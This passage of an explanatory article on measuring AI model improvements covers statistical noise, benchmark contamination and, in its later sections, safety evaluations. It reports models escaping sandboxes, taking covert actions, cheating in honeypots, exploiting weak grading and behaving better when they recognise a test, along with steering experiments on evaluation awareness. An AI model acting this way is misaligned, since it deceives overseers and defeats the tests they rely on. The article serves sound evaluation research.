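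In practice the benefit can be larger, because Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Wang also followed two training runs that began from the same model, testing both repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

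Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying. On a true-or-false test, a model may then always get right the questions it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong those it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The random variation between runs becomes fixed variation between questions, which averaging over repeated runs can't remove. The average score can also shift, so the evaluator may be measuring something different from what users get.

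Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and report only the spread between repeated runs. That spread is enough to judge whether an update changed the score on these particular 500 questions, but judging whether the update made the model better at this kind of question requires including the data noise too.

### What a small net gain can hide

The table of gained and lost questions comes from one run of each version, so a gained question may be one that the new version has learned to solve or one that both versions get right about half the time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate the two cases with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error.

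Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. The index is the change in the share of correct answers divided by the estimated standard error of that change. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which here meant a change of at least two answers out of ten.

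| | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Qwen improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254, for a net gain of 2.8 points. Such offsetting changes behind a small net gain are known as churn. Both models improved in psychology and economics, but Llama got better at law and worse at physics, while Qwen did the reverse. A physicist who upgraded to Llama 3.1 because of its higher overall score would probably have got worse results on physics questions.

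Some of this churn is probably noise, particularly for Llama. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions in a pair, and answers to most of those questions hardly varied because a model almost always got them right or almost always got them wrong. The resulting threshold is too low for questions with less consistent answers. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their totals out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index will wrongly count the question as changed. The paper's check against chance doesn't rule this out, because it shuffles the version labels, which appears to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations rather than whether the changes exceed noise. The paper also gives two different totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591.

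The Qwen result is much more solid because the changes were so large. Half of the changed questions moved by at least nine answers out of ten. Cacioli didn't test the strongest models, so we don't know whether this holds for them.

For the Llama pair only, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method of asking each question once at zero temperature. The single run missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, or 42%. Of the 329 changes that the single run flagged, 83 (25%) were not reliable. Those 83 are only about 5% of the unchanged questions, not 25% as the paper's abstract states. The 42% is probably too high as well, since some of the changes that the single run missed may have been noise in the index. A developer who wants to find out which questions an update broke should still run each question several times, because a single run can't show whether a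 wrong answer is due to the update or to chance.

### New questions of matched difficulty

If a gain remains after these checks, the next explanation to test is contamination. The most direct test is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the best-known early example. They commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

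Matching the difficulty of the two sets took most of the effort. The annotators, working without language models, wrote problems that needed a specified number of steps, so that the mix of step counts matched GSM8k's. A second group solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. It also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers in the two sets matched, because large numbers are harder for models.

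The team then tested how well the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text older than GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets, but this check is probably weak because they could solve few problems of either kind.

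Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop, but their training data may still have included GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them than that the data were clean. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

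A model whose score drops a lot may still be able to do more than memorise. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

This design loses the advantage of pairing because the old and new questions are different. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores near 80%, the margin of error on one model's drop in score is about 3 points. Smaller drops are weak evidence of a real difference unless they appear across a whole family of models.

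### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Writing 1,205 problems by hand takes a lot of work. Using questions with known dates, such as problems from a yearly competition, takes less. A model can't have been trained on questions that appeared after its training data ended, so a drop in its score at that date suggests that it was trained on some of the earlier ones.

The weakness is that questions may also get harder over time. A second model with a later cutoff helps distinguish this from contamination. If the competition became harder in March, both models should do worse from March onwards, whereas contamination should make each model's score fall at its own cutoff. Cutoff dates can be misleading, though, because developers sometimes add newer data in later stages of training. A competition may also reuse an old problem with different numbers, so a question published after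 the cutoff can still closely resemble one in the training data.

Fresh questions are also often scarce. Bowyer and colleagues note that LiveBench, a benchmark with frequently updated questions, averages 55 examples per task. At a score of 70%, the margin of error on that many questions is about 12 points.

### Dividing a gain between old and fresh questions

Both designs give a set of fresh questions to set beside the old ones. With two versions of a model and two sets of questions, an analyst can estimate how much of the gain between versions came from contamination. The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the affected group minus the change in a similar group that was not affected, and here the groups are sets of questions:

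| | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 60% |
| New version | 72% | 65% |
| Gain | 12 points | 5 points |

The new version can't have seen the fresh questions, so its 5-point gain on them estimates its real improvement. Contamination may explain the remaining 12 − 5 = 7 points of its gain on the old questions.

This works if the two sets are equally hard for both versions, apart from any contamination. The old version's equal scores support that assumption only for the old version. If the old set contains more geometry, and the new version's developer added a lot of geometry to its training, the new version would gain more on the old set even without having seen any of its questions.

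Comparing gains in percentage points also causes problems if one set is easier than the other. Going from 60% to 72% multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.7. The same increase in that ratio on a fresh set where the old version scores 90% would raise the score to only about 94%. The gains would be 12 and 4 points, and the 8-point difference would be wrongly attributed to contamination even though there was none.

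The 7 points also measure only how much more contamination helped the new version than the old one. If both versions had seen the old questions and benefited equally, both scores would be too high, but the gain between them would be about right. Contamination therefore distorts claims of progress between versions only if it helped one version more than the other.

This estimate has a wider margin of error than either gain. If each gain has a margin of 3 points, their difference has a margin of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, so the 7-point difference is distinguishable from zero. With a fifth as many fresh questions, the margin on the difference would be just over 7 points, and a 7-point difference could no longer be distinguished from zero.

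### Giving every model the same practice

Fresh questions don't help when a developer has trained a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from the test. This training raises scores on the old and fresh questions alike, so its effect cancels out of the difference-in-differences and looks like real improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare. Their solution is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it.

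They applied this to 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. To allow for differences in the computing power used in training, they fitted

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power, c is the level of log C below which models only guess, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The newer models' lead at equal computing power is θ. The practice consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8k.

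| Comparison | Test | Lead before the same practice | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8k | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models given extra practice over the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models given extra practice over the same models without it | GSM8k | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

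For the last two rows, the researchers created the lead themselves by training some copies of the older models on the task but not others. The gap was about as large as the one between the older and newer models, and it disappeared when both groups got the same training on the task.

The practice may remove more than an unfair advantage. Training on 600,000 maths problems probably teaches a model some maths as well as the format of the test. If the newer models had learned more maths from their original training data, the practice would let the older ones catch up, hiding a real difference in ability. The experiment therefore shows that older models can match the newer models' lead on GSM8k with relatively little extra training, but it doesn't rule out that the newer models were better at maths beforehand.

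The case is stronger for MMLU, because another experiment changed the question format without training any models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the answer options and measured which option each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points once the same questions listed the options. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

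Those results are from 2023 and 2024 models. The method requires someone to choose the practice material, a weakness that Wang and Heckel (2026) addressed in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They found that one small maths model's score on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection its 1,000 training examples came from.

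Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first learns the format by practising on that question through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. It generates many answers to each question, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common one. To check whether practising on the test questions contaminated the results, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The choice of the initial question changed the results by less than a point.

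One study used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. The published scores of those versions were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost vanished once all the models had been given the same practice training. Part of the 27 points may come from differences in set-up, since the scores came from several papers. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept its lead, which suggests that equal practice doesn't simply erase every difference. The evidence comes mainly from small maths models, and the method requires the ability to train the models being compared, so independent testers can't use it on most commercial models.

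### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both flawed questions and contamination. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and the change is checked with hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

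The auditors had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

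The 59.4% refers to the 138 difficult tasks, so it covers about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 84%, not far above the scores that leading models had already reached.

This makes success on a flawed task informative. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. That information apparently came from Django's public documentation rather than from the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks in an ordinary run, they contributed about 6 points to its score. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, and the older models may have solved some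 of the same tasks.

OpenAI then looked for memorisation more directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns and try to get them to reveal details they could know only from training. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact task wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the correct answers during the questioning and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

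The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI says that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but doesn't estimate how many points this added. Those models may also have been better at programming in general. And if successive versions had all seen the same tasks, their scores could all be too high while the gains between versions were still accurate.

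To estimate the contribution of contamination, someone would have to compare the gain between two versions on the old tasks with the gain on new tasks from the same 12 projects, dated after both training cutoffs and reviewed for the same flaws. A cheaper check would compare the gains on the flawed and sound tasks within the benchmark. A new version that gains much more on tasks whose descriptions omit necessary information has probably learned that information somewhere else. (Better guessing of what a project's programmers would do could produce the same pattern.)

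OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of memorisation on it, and none reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI has since reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise is far too large to be chance, but better models, better scaffolds and contamination could all have contributed. SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks from private code, which models are much less likely to have seen. If the same models had gained far less on the private tasks with the same scaffolds, contamination would be a likely reason, unless those tasks were harder for other reasons.

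## Experiments on whether safety training caused a safety gain

Safety tests have the same problems with chance and contamination as other tests, and a model can also do well on them without being any safer in use. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, along with results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment for tests). In most of these scenarios, escaping from the sandbox was the only way to complete the task. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

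Safety training may have caused that fall. Greater capability may also have contributed, for example if the new model better understood where the sandbox ended. Or the model may have behaved better because it recognised the scenarios as tests. It voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will behave worse with customers. All of these explanations can be partly true, so the aim is to estimate how much each contributed.

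### Training one copy and not the other

A developer can measure the effect of safety training by taking two copies of a model, giving only one of them the safety training, and running the same tests on both. The copies start out identical, so any difference in their behaviour beyond chance comes from the extra training.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made this comparison in September 2025 with two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They were studying scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The training taught each model to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles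 forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone when it can't comply.

A model could do well by learning only what to do in the training scenarios. To guard against this, different researchers built the test environments independently, using other methods and other uses of the models. They produced 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI also ran a separate test of deception on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use:

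| | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

Rare but serious failures remained in the covert-action tests. The much smaller improvement in the chats is more worrying. OpenAI measured chat deception differently, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the models could tell the constructed scenarios were tests.

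A copy given no further training is also an imperfect control, because further training of any kind can shift a model's behaviour. A stricter design gives the second copy the same amount of training on neutral material, so the copies differ only in what they were trained on.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared trained and untrained models on ten kinds of failure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised the training methods. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and the control was the same model without the training.

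The agents tuned their methods on three to five safety benchmarks per failure. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Going from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving on only one. When they tuned on just one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

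Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. These results are better evidence than the scores on the tuning benchmarks, where each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods and probably owed some of its lead to luck. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

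The team then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores and tested the chosen ones with Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another over several turns and a judge model grades the conversation. The team had not used Petri results to choose the methods. The trained models did better on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length, and so did larger models trained with the same methods.

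In a final experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The agent had tuned its method on that same audit, so these scores don't show that the 2,400 examples produced most of the safety gain from Anthropic's full safety training.

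The comparison with an untrained copy also shows whether safety training damaged other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval. The ten methods that passed mostly preserved scores on MMLU and GSM8K. But scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers acknowledge that their check rules out only a collapse in scores, because it lets through drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

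That check is more lenient than it needs to be, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the intervals are equally wide, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 70% of the gap that the check requires, or 8 to 9 points here. By that standard, the five largest drops would probably count as real, and a paired comparison could detect smaller ones. The drops also suggest that some of the safety gains may have come from models getting worse at following instructions in general, including malicious ones.

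### Adjusting safety scores for capability

Outsiders rarely have a copy of a commercial model without its safety training. They usually see a new model that is both safer on tests and more capable. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit, and as substantially stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in every area of capability.

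Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models:

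capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z is a model's standardised score on a benchmark and w is the weight of that benchmark. This single number captured 71% of the variation between the chat models. The last step was to rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and to calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order. On every benchmark, a higher score means safer:

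| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal of harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
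| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks were like this. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, so a new model that is more capable but no more sycophantic has done better than expected from the trend.

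With only 26 models, a correlation has to exceed about 39% in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so the jailbreak result is compatible with no relationship. The models are also old. The strongest were about as capable as Llama 3 70B, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse requests and to reason. Ren and colleagues advise checking the correlations again whenever training methods change, so the figures in the table are best read as describing models of that period, not current ones.

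They prefer to build the adjustment into the test. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches reality, illustrates the need for this because it also rewards accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0475 (lower is better). Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy on MMLU, but only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

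For a benchmark without such a built-in adjustment, an analyst can fit a line through many models and subtract the gain that it predicts. Suppose safety scores rise by 0.6 points for each point of capability, and a new model gains 10 capability points and 9 safety points:

unexplained gain = 9 − 0.6 × 10 = 3 points

On this reasoning, an analyst could credit safety training with at most those 3 points, and even they may be scatter. If individual models typically lie 4 points above or below the line, the difference between two models will typically be off by √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

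The calculation also needs the slope of the line, which can't be determined from the correlations in the table. A correlation of 80% means the two rankings are similar, but safety scores could still rise by a lot or a little with each point of capability.

The adjustment gives the wrong answer if the safety training itself changed the model's capability. Capability is then a mediator between the training and the safety score. The adjusted estimate stays at 3 points whatever the training did to capability, while its true effect varies:

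| Effect of safety training on capability | Capability gain without it | Safety gain without it | True effect on safety | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Lowered it by 2 points | 12 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Raised it by 5 points | 5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3 |

The drops on IFEval suggest that the case in the second row can happen in practice. The case in the third row might happen if safety training teaches a model to check its own work, which would also help with ordinary tasks.

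The slope can also be wrong. Companies that train highly capable models may also spend more on safety training, in which case the slope of a line fitted across companies includes some of the effect of that training. If capability alone added only 0.3 points to the safety score per point of capability, it would explain 3 points of the gain in the example and leave 6 for safety training.

Base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, offer a partial check. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found a slope of 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models. Most of the relationship therefore existed before chat training, although the comparison is rough because they calculated capability scores separately for the two groups.

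### Changing the signs of a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts a comparison between versions if it changes behaviour and one version has more of it. Neither an untrained copy nor a capability adjustment rules this out. OpenAI found that its models became more aware of being evaluated after the anti-scheming training. They also became more aware after ordinary capability training, so a new model could look safer on tests even if its developer had done no safety training.

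OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the models' written reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted it. This is good evidence that awareness has some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the 33-fold reduction in o3's covert actions is due to awareness.

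A rough calculation shows how often the trained model would have to recognise tests for awareness alone to explain the drop in covert actions. Suppose that recognising a test prevents every covert action, and that o3 recognised 20% of the tests before the training. Its 13% overall rate would then come from the other 80% of tests, where the rate would be about 16%. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise 97.5% of the tests.

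The calculation that makes this seem implausible assumes that o3 is no better at recognising the tests on which it is most likely to act covertly than at recognising other tests. If the training made o3 recognise exactly the tests on which it would have acted covertly, an increase in awareness of only 12.6 percentage points would be enough. The average increase therefore can't settle the question unless we also know on which tests awareness increased.

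A simpler experiment changes the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put a model in a honeypot, a test environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat, and added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology:

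| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Improvement between versions | 23 points | 46 points | |

The new version looks 46 points better when the prompt announces a test, but only 23 points better when it doesn't. Test awareness may account for some of the 23 points too, since a model can recognise a honeypot without being told. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports results with the added line for only one environment. The line announcing a test might also act as a reminder to behave well. Adding a similar line that announces a speed benchmark would help separate this effect from test awareness.

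Researchers can also vary how realistic the whole test is. Over a larger set of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If this is also true on other tasks, much of the improvement on honeypots won't carry over to ordinary work.

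The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a realism filter for Anthropic's automated audits. Filtering reduces the number of scenarios that are obviously tests, but it can also change the mix of scenarios. If the most extreme scenarios are also the least realistic, the remaining ones will be less likely to elicit unsafe behavior, and all models will look safer. A comparison between model versions is fair only if both are tested on the same filtered set.

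A developer can also leave out a result that it doesn't trust. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to report full results on agentic misalignment, which covers harmful actions, such as blackmail, that a model takes while working on its own. This avoids publishing a misleadingly good score, but it leaves readers without a comparison with earlier models.

### Suppressing the internal representation of a test

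Editing the reasoning works only on awareness that the model puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models can internally distinguish tests from real use but rarely mention the difference. It also found that how clearly a model represents this distinction didn't reliably predict how much the distinction influenced the output. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that model underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down.

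Researchers therefore try to change the internal state directly, with a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for prompts that look like tests and for prompts that look like real use, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, that stands for "this is a test". While the model runs, they change its activations, h, to

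h + λv

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ should increase awareness and a negative one should suppress it. If bad behaviour rises when they suppress awareness, then awareness was probably keeping it down.

Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects on other tests. The steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have understated the effect of awareness.

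Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still behaved better than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This comparison favours the older models because they kept whatever benefit they got from awareness. If the steering removed most of the newer model's awareness, the result suggests that awareness didn't account for all of the improvement.

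The main objection is that steering may change more than the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic points out that Opus 4.6's reasoning about whether a situation is a test may be part of how it detects attempts to misuse it. Suppressing that reasoning would then make the model worse at detecting misuse, including by real customers, so bad behaviour would increase in the experiment even if the model behaved identically in tests and in real use. Strong steering can also damage a model.

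Mythos Preview's results are another reason for caution, because the steering directions probably changed something besides evaluation awareness. Across six steering conditions, those with more awareness tended to have more misaligned behaviour. We would expect the opposite if steering caused misbehaviour only by removing awareness, though six conditions are too few to prove much.

One control for such side effects is to steer with random directions of the same strength. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs without steering, in 12% with awareness suppressed, and in 9% on average with random directions. Disturbing the model in any way then accounts for 4 points of the 7-point increase, and suppressing awareness accounts for the other 3. Estimating the average well requires several random directions, because any one of them may happen to affect the behaviour.

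Steering with random directions tests whether the effect comes from general disruption. To test whether the chosen direction is specific to awareness, researchers can steer with a different concept. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about as much as features for scheming did. The comparison excluded settings in which more than 10% of the model's code was invalid, which guards against mistaking damage to the model for an effect of the concept. Researchers who tested only the scheming features might have concluded that awareness was closely tied to scheming.

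*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model's awareness of being tested in both directions, using Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and a test of whether models favour their own survival. Suppressing awareness hardly changed the measured bias, while increasing awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper treats the first result as evidence that awareness wasn't distorting the test. But the model used words associated with testing in only 0.8% of its answers to begin with, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

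Steering the model to increase its awareness raised the share of answers that expressed awareness from 0.8% to only 5.2%. That 4.4-point rise is too small to explain the 16.8-point drop in bias. Either the model did not put most of the added awareness into words, or the steering affected the answers in some other way.

Telling a model that it isn't being tested may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker when a situation looks like an evaluation. Denying in the prompt that the scenario was an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and steering was less effective. Stating that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a developer can also test a model after deploying it. More capable models may not believe either statement.

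The effects of steering are also hard to compare between versions of a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that steering Olmo3-7B, an open model, had a stronger effect after later stages of training, and that steering at the wrong layer became more harmful. The same λ is therefore a different treatment before and after safety training. If suppressing awareness changes the new version more than the old one, the new version may depend more on awareness, or it may just respond more to steering.

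For its recent models, Anthropic also reports how often awareness appears to influence a decision. An AI investigator examines the model's internal states during an audit, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level. The table sets those shares beside the sandbox results from Help Net Security:

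| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A high score doesn't show whether the choice was safer or more harmful than it would otherwise have been. It also rests on a judge's reading of the model's internal states, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes them.

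Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same awareness score, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox more than six times as often. Differences in awareness can't explain that gap unless they were much larger in the sandbox than in the audits. To find out how much awareness contributed to the improvement from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2, Anthropic could rerun the sandbox scenarios on both models with awareness suppressed, and again with random steering. If Mythos 5.2 kept most of its 18-point advantage with awareness suppressed, awareness would be a poor explanation for it.

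## Keeping scores comparable when the test itself changes

The comparisons so far give different models the same test. Keeping the same test gets harder the longer a series runs. A test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. Auditors may also find errors in it, as OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified. The test's makers then correct or replace it, and the new version is usually harder or easier than the old one. Anyone who treats scores from both versions as one series will mistake the change of test for a change in the models.

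The basic remedy is to run some models on both versions of the test. Those models haven't changed, so any difference beyond chance between their two scores comes from the test. An analyst can use that difference to convert the scores of models run on only one version to the other version's scale.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of success against human time and finds where it crosses 50%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

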